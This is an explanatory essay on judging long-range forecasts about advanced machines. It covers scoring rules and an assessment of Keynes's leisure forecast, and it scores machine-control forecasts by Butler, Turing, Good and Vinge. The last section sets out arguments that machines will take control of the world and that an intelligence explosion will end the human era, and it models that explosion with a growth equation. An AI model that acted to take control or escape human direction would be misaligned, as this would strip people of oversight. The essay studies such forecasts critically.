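# Long-range forecasts of advanced machines, from a life of leisure to machine control, and how to judge them

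## What a long-range forecast claims and how it is scored

People have predicted the long-run effects of advanced machines since at least the middle of the nineteenth century, and most have predicted one of two outcomes. A leisure forecast is a prediction that machines will do most of the necessary work, so that people work far less or not at all. In 1930, the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that a working week of about fifteen hours might be enough within a hundred years. A machine-control forecast is a prediction that machines, not people, will come to decide what happens in the world. In 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler wrote in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, that machines would in time rule the world and everyone in it.

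Current writing about artificial intelligence (AI) goes to the same two extremes. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) describes a hopeful one, in which superintelligent machines serve human interests and eliminate disease and even ageing, and a fearful one, in which a ruthless few control robot armies or machines whose aims conflict with ours make the planet uninhabitable. Avin uses the biologist Drew Endy's phrase "the half pipe of doom" for debates that consider only these extremes, and asks for more work on the wide range of possibilities in between.

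The most important difference between Keynes and Butler for judging their forecasts is that only Keynes named a quantity and a year. In 2030 anyone can check his forecast by looking up the hours that people work, but there will never be a year in which a reader could declare Butler wrong.

### Forecasts, scenarios and conditional forecasts

A forecast is a claim that some event will happen, usually by some date, and a careful forecaster gives it a probability. A scenario describes a course of events, with or without a probability, and its author may consider it the most likely future or just one worth preparing for. The US National Academies argued in a 2010 review of technology forecasting that a forecast can succeed without being accurate, partly because nobody can know beforehand whether it is accurate unless it states something already known. This is a fair defence of scenarios as planning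 aids, since a ministry can sensibly rehearse for an event it thinks unlikely, but it does not help a reader who mistakes a scenario for a prediction. Fiction is even weaker evidence because, as Avin points out, novelists and scriptwriters have to entertain, tend to give the machine a body, and answer to almost nobody for misleading their audience about the future.

A conditional forecast is a forecast of what happens if something else happens first. Much of the argument about machine control takes this form. Someone may put 50% on machines taking control if people build machines far more capable than themselves this century, and 10% on people building them. That person's probability of machine control by this route is 5%, and a reader who remembers only the 50% will overestimate it tenfold. Forecasters can score a conditional forecast only if its condition is met. Some now link conditional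 questions into trees because they can score a forecast early if its condition is met early.

### The rule that decides who was right

A forecast can be scored only if it has a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance that decides whether the forecast came true. Old forecasts often lack one. In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a long-range forecasting study predicting that by 2000 automation would have moved on from menial robot services to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, asks whether a machine would count if it could pass IQ tests but do nothing else, or if it could beat people at chess. If chess is enough, the prediction came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, but it failed if the machine has to be intelligent in general.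 By contrast, a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked by measurement. The measured figure was about 370, so the forecast was too high by about 10 parts per million.

Some claims cannot be scored this way because the forecaster cares about something that no statistic captures. A footnote in the edition of Muehlhauser's article published by Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he wrote it for, describes a workaround. The forecaster writes down the vague claim with examples of what would and would not satisfy it, names a judge to rule on it later, and gives a probability for the judge's verdict. For one such question, on whether a disputed form of nuclear energy would prove effective before 2019, two people were chosen to settle it, with three physicists in case they disagreed. The drawback is that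 the forecaster must now predict how the judge will think as well as what will happen in the world.

### Scoring probabilities

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose Ann and Ben answered the same three questions about one country, each with a ten-year deadline that has now passed.

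| Event | Happened? | Ann | Ann's squared gap | Ben | Ben's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average working week falls below 30 hours | No | 10% | 0.01 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Machines do most warehouse picking | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| An AI system sets interest rates without human approval | No | 80% | 0.64 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | 0.22 | | 0.10 |

Ann did better than Ben on two of the three questions, but her overall score was clearly worse because one confident mistake added more to her penalty than all of Ben's hedging added to his. Her score was only slightly better than 0.25, which is what a person always gets by answering 50% to every question.

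Squaring the gap gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* and reports *f*, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which is smallest when *f* equals *p*. Someone who believes 70% and reports 70% expects a penalty of 0.21. Rounding up to 100% for effect raises the expected penalty to 0.30. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

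A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. Three questions are far too few to measure calibration. Calibration is also not enough to make a forecaster good. If one country in ten will change its borders, a forecaster who knows this and gives every country a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which countries are more likely to change.

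That is why scores need a baseline, a simple rival forecast such as "no change" or "the trend continues", which a forecaster must beat to show skill. The need is obvious when events are rare. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and non-specialists which of 21 listed candidates (20 countries and terrorist groups) would become declared nuclear powers. When Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, 5 of the 42 forecasts at the 25-year range had come true. Someone who gave every candidate a 0% chance would have scored 0.12, and someone who somehow knew the overall frequency and gave every candidate 12% would have scored 0.10. Ben's 0.10 was much better than Ann's 0.22, but it would show no skill on questions like these.

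### When a forecast is informative

A forecast can include a date and a probability and still give readers no evidence about whether it is true until that date. Earlier evidence is possible only if some observation before then is more likely if the forecast is true than if it is false. The ratio of those two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the forecast is true after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

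A reader might give a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, to a leisure forecast that machines will do most paid work within twenty years. The reader also judges that average working hours have a 40% chance of dropping noticeably within five years if the forecast is true and a 10% chance if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 4. If hours drop, the odds become 4 to 4 and belief in the forecast should rise to 50%. If they do not, the likelihood ratio is 60% to 90%, or two thirds, and belief should fall to about 14%. The fall is smaller than the rise because a drop in hours was improbable to begin with. Belief must still fall somewhat, since an observation is evidence for a forecast only if its absence would lower confidence in it.

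Now suppose that companies announce impressive new machines in each of the next five years. That is about 99% likely whether or not most paid work is going to disappear, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader's estimate should stay at 20%. Much of the evidence people cite for forecasts about machines is of this kind. Butler's prediction is an extreme case because it gives no date and no intermediate step, so a century without machine control is nearly as probable if he was right as if he was wrong.

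The two probabilities are judgments, and a believer and a sceptic may disagree about them. But to estimate them, both must say what they expect to see. If neither can name anything on which their expectations differ, they currently have no disagreement that evidence could settle.

### Why detail misleads

A story in which A happens and then B happens cannot be more probable than A alone, because A happens whenever both do. Each added detail therefore lowers the probability or leaves it unchanged. A scenario with ten steps, each 80% likely given the steps before it, has a probability of about 11%.

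Readers tend to feel the opposite. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared as a student about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. Some of those students may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". When Tversky and Kahneman ruled out that reading by adding "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still wrongly chose the feminist bank teller.

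Professional forecasters did no better with real-world events. In 1982 the two psychologists asked 115 analysts at a forecasting congress to estimate the probability of events in the coming year. One group judged a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The other judged a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a suspension. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, which made it seem more than three times as likely. A scenario about machines that includes companies, motives and months can seem more likely to its readers in the same way.

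Counting cases seems to reduce this error. In a different problem, about a health survey, most people broke the rule when Tversky and Kahneman asked for percentages, but only about a quarter did when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description. A reader of scenarios can do the same by imagining 100 futures in which the opening chapter happens and estimating how many of them reach the ending.

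A low probability for one detailed route to machine control is compatible with a much higher probability for machine control by any route, because many different routes may lead to the same outcome. And while adding detail to a forecast lowers its probability, allowing more time raises it. Tetlock and colleagues use the example of nuclear war, where a 1% chance every year, independent from year to year, gives a 63.4% chance over a century. People who average the yearly chances wrongly arrive at 1%, and people who add them wrongly arrive at 100%. Detail is also useful when it includes dated intermediate steps, because observers can check those long before the final outcome.

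### What past forecasts can teach

Muehlhauser tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more usually are, and concluded that past exercises teach very little about this. One reason is vague wording, and another is missing data. Even a precise forecast of how many cities would pass a million people by 2000 took guesswork to check. Forecasters also seldom gave probabilities, which makes their records hard to judge, because being right half the time is good for someone who claimed 50% confidence but poor for someone who claimed 90%. Most used words like "possibly" or "likely" instead. In 1967, for example, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener called a hundred innovations "very likely".

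The forecasts also lacked baselines, so nobody can tell whether a forecaster with many hits had skill or had picked easy questions. Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, since the people who ran even the best-known exercises apparently never went back to check them. Almost no one ran competing methods on the same questions, so it is unclear what produced a good result.

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only two made a significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and accuracy was higher over shorter horizons. The long-term forecasts they studied were worse than a random guess, a conclusion that the philosopher Christian Tarsney quotes in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*. Forecasts about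 computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, but the researchers could not explain why.

Muehlhauser then commissioned a follow-up from a member of the same team, published as *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018). Mullins checked 423 forecasts on subjects from population to energy and did not find the effect of horizon. The success rate was 34% both at ten years (16 of 47) and at eleven to twenty years (42 of 124), and 37% beyond twenty years (94 of 252). A random guess would have been right 21% of the time.

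The level success rates make the longer forecasts look better than they are, however. Mullins counted a dated forecast as a success if its error was within 30% of the predicted interval, which allows three years either way at ten years and nine at thirty. She also assumed that an event could fall anywhere in a span of 59 years. On that assumption, a blind guess succeeds about 10% of the time at ten years and about 31% at thirty, so forecasts beat chance by much less as the horizon grows. Muehlhauser advises against drawing strong conclusions from the study.

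Kott and Perconti reached a more favourable conclusion in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018), judging the accuracy of forecasts made in the 1990s for 2020 "respectably high". However, Muehlhauser thinks their study has most of the weaknesses above.

The Tetlock data avoid more of these problems because the questions had fixed wording, probabilities and baselines from the start. On nuclear proliferation, specialists averaged a Brier score of 0.034 and non-specialists 0.057 across the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts combined. Giving every country the overall frequency would have scored about 0.08. On border changes and secession, specialists (0.097) did no better than non-specialists (0.092), and error grew with the forecast horizon about two and a half times as fast as it did on proliferation. The samples were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and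 34 in 1997, and a coarse scale pushed 65% of all answers to zero.

Forecasts can show some skill 25 years ahead, at least when the forecaster is choosing among known candidates for a kind of event that has happened before. No country has stopped needing most of its workers, and machines have never taken control of one, so anyone forecasting either event has no past frequency to start from.

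## Keynes's fifteen-hour week

Keynes tried out his ideas about the distant future on student societies in 1928. Pecchi and Piga write in *Revisiting Keynes*, a 2008 collection of economists' replies to Keynes, that he reworked them into a lecture in Madrid in June 1930, as the Great Depression was setting in. Many of his listeners feared lasting decline. In the printed essay, *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes argued that the slump was a growing pain and that living standards would keep rising for another century.

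### From compound growth to leisure

Keynes began by arguing that the standard of life in the civilised parts of the world at most doubled between about 2000 BC and 1700, because people made few important inventions and did not accumulate capital. After that, important inventions became more common and capital accumulated. To show the power of compound growth, he took the £40,000 that Elizabeth I invested out of Francis Drake's plunder of 1580 and said that, growing at 3¼% a year, it would match the £4 billion that Britain held abroad in 1930. His figures are approximate, since £40,000 grows to about £2.9 billion in 350 years at exactly 3¼% and needs a rate of 3.34% to reach £4 billion. Over such a span, an error of less than a tenth of a percentage point in the rate changes the result by more than a quarter.

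He then applied the same method to the future. If capital grew by 2% a year, the world would have more than seven times as much in a century, and he thought technical efficiency was rising by more than 1% a year. He predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries", meaning roughly Europe and North America, would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. He did not explain how he got that range from the two rates. In a standard modern growth model, with a steady population and capital earning about a third of all income, his two rates imply income growth of about 1.7% a year, or roughly fivefold in a century. Ohanian (2008), in *Back to the Future with Keynes*, also finds Keynes's implicit reasoning about growth remarkably close to modern theory.

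Rising income does not by itself shorten the working week, so Keynes needed another step in his argument. He divided human needs into absolute ones, which we feel whatever other people have, and relative ones, which we feel only because satisfying them puts us above others. He conceded that relative needs might be insatiable, but argued that people could meet their absolute needs and would then prefer to spend their energy on things other than getting richer. The leisure forecast depends on this step, which is the weakest part of the essay. Keynes gave no income at which absolute needs would be satisfied and no evidence that people stop there, and he left relative needs out of the rest of the argument after admitting that they might have no limit.

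He also made his forecast conditional on there being no important wars and no important increase in population. Read strictly, the forecast stopped applying when war broke out in 1939. But war or population growth could excuse his error about working hours only by making people poorer than he expected, and they did not end up poorer than he expected.

### Whether fifteen hours was a prediction

Keynes wrote "I would predict" about living standards, but about hours he wrote only that working three hours a day, or fifteen a week, might "put off the problem for a great while". The problem was idleness. He believed that habits bred over countless generations would leave most people unhappy without some work, so society should share out whatever work remained. As The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, points out in *Why didn't we get the four-hour workday?*, fifteen hours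 was his guess at how much work people would need to feel content. Production might require even less.

The date is also vague. Keynes said that within a hundred years the economic problem might be solved "or be at least within sight of solution". He warned that people would have to keep treating avarice as useful for at least another hundred years. A lenient judge could say the short week was not due until after 2030.

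The essay contains one forecast with a range and a date, about income, and one illustrative figure, about hours. Keynes gave no probability for either. Still, he would not have written of a fifteen-hour week if he had expected a forty-hour week in 2030. The fairest reading is that he expected hours to fall very far, and that forecast can be scored.

Others made similar forecasts, which the American economist Stuart Chase gathered in *The Economy of Abundance* (1934), quoted by The Roots of Progress. The technocrats, a movement that wanted engineers to run the economy, promised a sixteen-hour week and $20,000 a year for every family. The electrical engineer Charles Steinmetz foresaw a two-hour day, Walter Polakov proposed four days of six hours, and Harold Rugg put the week at sixteen to twenty hours. The inventor Buckminster Fuller calculated that four million Americans, each working 364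 hours a year, could supply the basic necessities of the whole country.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of these writers were estimating how little labour it would take to produce a fixed list of goods if industry stopped wasting effort, and Chase used the results to argue for central direction of the economy. Such estimates describe capacity, and they forecast working hours only if people stop adding goods to the list. The idea lasted beyond the decade, and Kahn and Wiener described a similar 1,100-hour working year in 1967.

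### What the numbers require

Income that grows by 1.4% a year is four times as high after a century, and at 2.1% it is eight times as high. A shorter week needs faster growth than that, because people must produce the extra income in less time. Estimates of the working week around 1930 run from about 45 to 48 hours. If the week falls from 45 hours to 15, each hour must yield three times as much just to keep income where it was. Four times the income then takes 12 times the output per hour, and eight times the income takes 24 times. The yearly growth rates are

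12^(1/100) − 1 ≈ 2.5% and 24^(1/100) − 1 ≈ 3.2%.

*Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work* (Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the world's output per hour has risen about 24-fold, but over the 225 years since 1800. Europe's output per hour grew 3.4% a year between 1950 and 1990, while it was catching up with the United States. No world region in the data has kept up that pace for a century.

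Keynes's figures also imply that people would take a larger share of productivity gains as free time than they have since 1800. If output per hour grows 12- to 24-fold while hours fall by two thirds, then hours fall by 0.35% to 0.44% for each 1% rise in productivity (ln 3 divided by ln 24 and by ln 12). Andreescu and colleagues found that hours have fallen by only about 0.15% for each 1% rise since 1800. At that rate, even the productivity growth Keynes needed would have shortened a 45-hour week only to between 28 and 31 hours.

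Keynes lacked those data, but he could have extended the trend. The full-time week in the United States fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930, according to Friedman's *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (2015). The same fall in hours over the next century would give a 25-hour week in 2030, and the same proportional fall would give 32. The average in 2012 was 38.5 hours, so Keynes's forecast of 15 was off by 23.5. A forecast of no change would have been off by 8.5, and one that extended the proportional trend by 6.5. The comparison will look much the same in 2030 unless current forecasts that work will soon be optional come true very quickly.

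The economists Boppart and Krusell describe a steady long-run fall in working hours across many countries, at a little under half a percent a year. Hours would have to fall by 1.1% a year to go from 45 a week to 15 in a century.

### Scores for the separate parts

The most careful assessment of the forecast is by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts. *The 15-Hour Week* (Crafts, 2021) compares Britain in 1931 with Britain in 2011, nineteen years before the end of Keynes's hundred-year forecast. It counts only men's work, because Keynes was clearly writing about men, and takes a fifteen-hour week as 780 hours a year. For the lifetime measures, Crafts had to guess what Keynes would have said, so he assumed a 780-hour year, retirement at 65, and the life expectancy that experts predicted in the 1930s.

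| Measure | Implied by Keynes | Actual change, 1931–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person | 4 to 8 times higher by 2030 | 5.2 times higher |
| Men's paid hours per year | from 2,500 to 780 (down 69%) | from 2,500 to 1,840 (down 26%) |
| Men's waking hours per week outside paid work | up 52% | up 20% |
| Men's lifetime hours outside paid work | up 53% | up 58% |
| Men's lifetime leisure, without housework | up 57% | up 42% |

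Income reached the range Keynes forecast two decades early, but paid hours fell by well under half as much as he imagined. He seems, however, to have underestimated the growth in lifetime hours outside paid work. A man of 20 could expect 4.7 years of retirement in 1931 and 16.4 in 2011. Holidays grew from 2.2 weeks a year to 5.8.

Crafts concludes that on this view the outcome exceeded Keynes's expectations. His calculation is sound, but the result depends on longer lives. Most of the extra retirement, 8.8 of 11.7 years, comes from lower death rates, which Keynes did not discuss. The benchmark also uses the life expectancy of 1961. With the life expectancy and retirement pattern of 2011 and a 780-hour year, Crafts's formula gives an increase of about 85%, well above the 58% that men actually gained. Lifetime hours of paid work, like annual hours, fell less than in the benchmark, by 25% rather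 than 67%. Keynes was wrong about how much people would work, but the extra years of life made up for much of the difference.

The accuracy of Keynes's income forecast also depends on whose income one counts, because he never defined "standard of life". He was about right for American output per person, which was on course for his eightfold rise when Friedman wrote. But median family income grew much more slowly, so for that measure he was too optimistic. At its 1947 to 2012 growth rate, it would rise only about 3.5 times in a century, just below the bottom of his range. For the world as a whole he was far too pessimistic, since Fabrizio Zilibotti calculated in the Pecchi and Piga collection that living standards would rise 17-fold in a century if they kept growing at their average rate from the second half of the twentieth century.

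Keynes's forecast of shorter hours looks worse when women's paid work is counted. In the United States, hours of paid work per adult rose by about 10% between 1970 and 2005, because many more women took jobs. *Global Working Hours*, which combines labour force surveys from 160 countries, finds that men work shorter hours in richer countries, but women's employment offsets this, so hours per adult hardly vary with a country's level of development. The International Monetary Fund (2026), in *How Much Does the World Work?*, puts the current average at 43 hours a week per worker and about 25 per adult, employed or not.

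### Why hours fell less than income rose

Crafts's data can be used to check whether Britain could have had the fifteen-hour week. If everyone in 2011 had cut their hours in the same proportion as a move from 1,840 to 780 hours a year, and output per hour had stayed the same, income per person would have been about 2.2 times its 1931 level, or roughly what it was in the mid-1960s. Britons could have worked fifteen hours a week at that income, but very few chose to or had the chance.

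Higher pay lets people afford more time off (the income effect), but it also makes each hour off cost more in lost pay (the substitution effect). Keynes assumed in effect that the income effect would be much stronger. Gary Becker and Luis Rayo, in a chapter that Econlib quotes, note that Lionel Robbins published an article on this conflict in the same year as Keynes's essay. They think Keynes was misled by the example of the English gentlemen around him, who lived on income from property and so lost no pay by taking an afternoon off. Harford (2015), in *The rewards for working hard are too big for Keynes’s vision*, contrasts them with a partner in a modern New York law firm who is just as rich but earns her money by billing for her hours.

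The two effects explain how pay can rise without the week getting shorter, but not why American hours fell for well over a century and then stopped falling around 1970.

Many economists answer that wants grew with income. Robert Frank, in the Pecchi and Piga collection, argues that Keynes went wrong by treating relative needs as a wish to outdo the neighbours. People want things of good quality, and what counts as good depends on what others have, even for buyers who are not vain. Some new goods also become necessities. Nearly half of American households had a telephone in 1930, Friedman notes, and a household without one today is cut off from everyone else. British consumption per person rose 4.7-fold between 1931 and 2011, but this doesn't show whether the desire for more goods led people to work long hours or the long hours led them to buy more. Friedman objects to the version of the argument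 in which the variety of goods kept people at work. Variety was also growing before 1970, so it would have to have grown faster afterwards to explain why working hours stopped falling, and he knows of nobody who has argued that it did.

Friedman's explanation is that most people never received the income Keynes predicted. The real income of the median American family grew by 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973 but by only 0.6% a year from 1973 to 2007, and the working week stopped shrinking at about the time income growth slowed. Robert Skidelsky, Keynes's biographer, made the same case for Britain and the United States in *Labor's Paradise Lost*, an essay for Project Syndicate. He wrote that the well-off had seized most of the productivity gains of the previous thirty years, so most people were not four or five times better off than in 1930. He also wrote that advertising inflames the desire to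 consume.

The timing fits the United States well and Britain badly. Skidelsky says that working hours have not fallen since the early 1980s, but in Crafts's series British men's annual hours fell by 12% between 1951 and 1981 and by another 11% between 1981 and 2011, when inequality was growing. The disagreement is partly about the measure, since a standard week can stay at forty hours while holidays get longer. If slow income growth were the main reason for long hours, the people whose incomes grew fastest should have cut their hours most. Yet highly educated British men did slightly more paid work in 2014 than in 1974, while men with little education did about 38 minutes a day less.

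Freeman argues in *Why Do We Work More than Keynes Expected?* that inequality lengthens hours by raising the reward for getting ahead. People have more reason to stay late when a promotion would double their salary than when pay varies little. He reports that advanced countries with more unequal pay work longer hours, as do occupations with more unequal pay within the United States. These patterns could reflect other differences between countries and jobs, but they are consistent with the long hours of the rich, which the simple version of the inequality argument doesn't explain.

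Freeman's other explanation is that people value work for itself. Surveys find that unemployment makes people unhappy by more than the lost income would suggest, and he thinks many would want to work more than fifteen hours in almost any circumstances. Jobs have also improved. The Roots of Progress cites the economist Robert Gordon's estimate that 47% of American jobs in 1910 were "disagreeable", meaning farm work, manual labour and domestic service, against 3% in 2009. The economists Epstein and Kimball's formal model shows that steady improvement in jobs can keep hours constant even when the income effect is stronger than the substitution effect. Friedman doubts that better jobs explain why hours stopped falling in the 1970s, because Americans had been leaving farms and factory floors for decades before then while their hours fell. Keynes had also allowed for a need to work, but he thought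 three hours a day would satisfy it, which on Freeman's explanation was too low.

Counting unpaid housework, which the usual statistics miss, makes Keynes's forecast look more accurate for later decades, but not for the years before 1970. *Where Keynes went wrong in Economic Possibilities For Our Grandchildren*, from the Adam Smith Institute, a British free-market think tank, argues that the great reduction in work came in housework, thanks to domestic machines. Estimates for Americans aged 25 to 54, which Crafts reproduces, give this little support for the first forty years after Keynes's essay. In 1930 women did 45.9 hours of housework and 10.1 hours of paid work a week, and in 1970 they did 39.1 and 15.7. Men's housework rose from 5.8 hours to 12.0 as their paid work fell from 44.7 to 40.1. The combined total for one man and one woman was 106.5 hours in 1930 and 106.9 in 1970. These early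 figures are reconstructions, since large time-use surveys began only in the 1960s. For 1965 to 2005, Harford cites a survey by Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst, who found that both men and women gained leisure, though far less than Keynes had expected, and that the best educated and highest paid were the exception.

Crafts also suggests that rising life expectancy helps explain why weekly hours in Britain fell more slowly than Keynes forecast while retirement grew fast. People who expect to live long after they stop working must save more while they work. Life expectancy for British men at 65 rose from 11.4 years to 18.3, so a man who wanted the same yearly income in old age needed about 1.6 times the savings. Cutting hours became more expensive too. For a man whose pension depends on his final salary, going half-time at 55 costs about 8.8 years of full pay over the rest of his life at the old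 life expectancy and 11 years at the new one. Crafts offers this as a plausible contributing cause and does not estimate how many weekly hours it accounts for.

All these explanations treat working hours mainly as something that individuals choose. Andreescu and colleagues object that bargaining and law have mostly set them. The world's working year shrank most between 1860 and 1980, when trade unions and workers' parties were strongest, and it shrank more in Europe than in the United States. The researchers accept that the slowdown since 1980 may partly reflect free time being worth less to people who already have weekends and holidays. But this does not explain why hours in recent decades fell more in rich Europe than in poorer regions where people work longer.

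Their best evidence is a comparison between rich countries. Workers in the United States, Germany and France now produce almost exactly the same amount per hour, and income per person is 20% to 30% higher in the United States only because Americans work more. Freeman, writing in the 2000s, estimated that employed Americans worked about 30% more hours a year than French or German workers, and noted that Americans typically left four days of a two-week holiday unused. Even if Keynes had forecast productivity perfectly in 1930, he could not have known from it how many hours people would work.

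## Butler, Turing and Good on machines taking control

Unlike Keynes, the people who predicted machine control mostly gave arguments instead of dated figures, so readers have to judge the arguments by their premises. Most of these arguments appear in four texts, by Butler, Turing, Good and Vinge, and each writer after Butler built on an earlier one. Turing referred to Butler, Good had worked with Turing, and Vinge quoted Good.

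### Two forecasts without dates

According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, Butler was a recent Cambridge graduate farming sheep on a remote New Zealand ranch when he took up the subject. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared in *The Press* in June 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Much of the letter is playful. Butler calls a watch a "little animal" and regrets that courtship between steam engines still seems remote.

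Butler argued that machines had developed far faster than plants and animals, and that people select useful machines much as nature selects living things. He also argued that people keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and that this power will one day serve machines as intellect has served us. He added that more people every day spent their lives tending machines. He concluded that machines would eventually hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". He expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, without a violent conquest, and probably to live better for it. The argument is weakest where it moves from self-regulation to intellect, because a governor that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed is not obviously a first step towards thinking.

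The mathematician Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, argued that engineers could build machines that closely imitate the human mind and learn from experience. He made the argument in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. Such machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so they would probably soon outstrip us. He concluded that at some stage we should have to expect them to take control, as in *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel in which Butler developed the idea of his letter. Turing's forecast is conditional, because he asked his listeners to assume for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible, and he gave no date for it.

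### Good's date and Good's conditional

The statistician Irving John Good worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

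The early steps of Good's argument follow almost directly from his definition, since a machine that beats everyone at every intellectual task also beats them at designing machines. But this doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, because improvements might get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them.

Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century and that it would be the last invention people needed to make. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he had guessed 1978. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he wrote of "a few decades" and proposed an association to deal with the dangers.

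Good's dated forecast failed, since the twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. How badly it failed depends on what he meant by "more probable than not". If he meant 51%, his Brier penalty is 0.26, about the same as for a 50% forecast. If he meant 95%, it is 0.90.

Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would follow if someone built the machine remains untested. No machine far surpassed people at every intellectual activity by 2000, and none does as of December 2026. The missed date is therefore evidence neither for nor against the claim.

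The missed date is slight evidence against the conditional, because one of Good's reasons supported both. He thought it "fairly probable" that if a machine of ordinary human intelligence were possible, an ultraintelligent one could be built for double the cost. In 1962 he had reasoned that the hard part would be building a machine as intelligent as a small lizard. He expected that matching a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times as much, and that matching a baby Newton's would cost a small percentage more than that. If Good underestimated how hard it is to reach human ability, he may also have underestimated how hard it is to go beyond it.

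### Vinge's window

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He expected computer hardware to keep improving steadily, and he had little doubt that if people could build a machine equal to a human, they could soon build a better one. Superhuman machines would then speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent machines. He thought competition made this process unstoppable, because any country that banned such machines would only ensure that someone else got them first. He concluded that the human era would end shortly after superhuman intelligence arrived.

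A friend had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising such things within thirty years, so he gave specific dates. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is now four years away.

Vinge also wrote that if he was wrong, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because designers would be unable to automate the complexity of their own work. Computing performance kept growing, but this was only mild evidence in his favour, because many people who doubted the singularity also expected computers to keep improving. His *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* presents the singularity as one of several scenarios, the one in which exponential hardware growth lasts long enough to create our successors.

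The main weakness of Vinge's forecast is that it is unclear what would count as its coming true. Besides AI, he allowed for superhuman intelligence to arise from networks that "wake up", biological enhancement, or interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhumanly intelligent. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. Judges could therefore disagree about whether the forecast had come true at any point from the first day of its window to 2030.

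| Claim | Date | Stated confidence | Condition | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863: machines rule the world | None | Certain | None | Cannot fail |
| Turing, 1951: machines take control | None | "Expect" | Thinking machines are possible | Untested |
| Good, 1962: intelligent machines transform science | 1978 | A guess | None | Failed |
| Good, 1965: someone builds an ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | Above 50% | None | Failed |
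| Good, 1965: an intelligence explosion follows | None | "Unquestionably" | Someone builds the machine | Untested |
| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Surprised otherwise | None | Open |
| Vinge, 1993: the human era ends | Shortly afterwards | No number | Superhuman intelligence exists | Untested |

### The explosion as a formula

A short equation shows what Good's step from better machines to an explosion requires:

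dA/dt = k·A^p

Here A is the machines' ability, dA/dt is the rate at which it grows, and k sets the starting speed. The exponent p measures how strongly ability speeds further improvement. If p is 1, doubling ability doubles the rate of improvement. If p is 0.5, it raises the rate by only 41%, and if p is 1.5, it nearly triples the rate.

If A starts at 1, the solution is A = e^(kt) when p = 1, and A = [1 + (1 − p)kt]^(1/(1 − p)) otherwise. With k = 0.2 a year, ability grows as follows.

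| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 9 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 10 | 4 | 7.4 | no finite value |

The three cases differ in how long each doubling takes. With p = 0.5, the first doubling takes 4.1 years and the next 5.9. With p = 1, every doubling takes 3.5 years. With p = 1.5, the doublings take 2.9 years, 2.1 years, 1.5 years and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into ten years.

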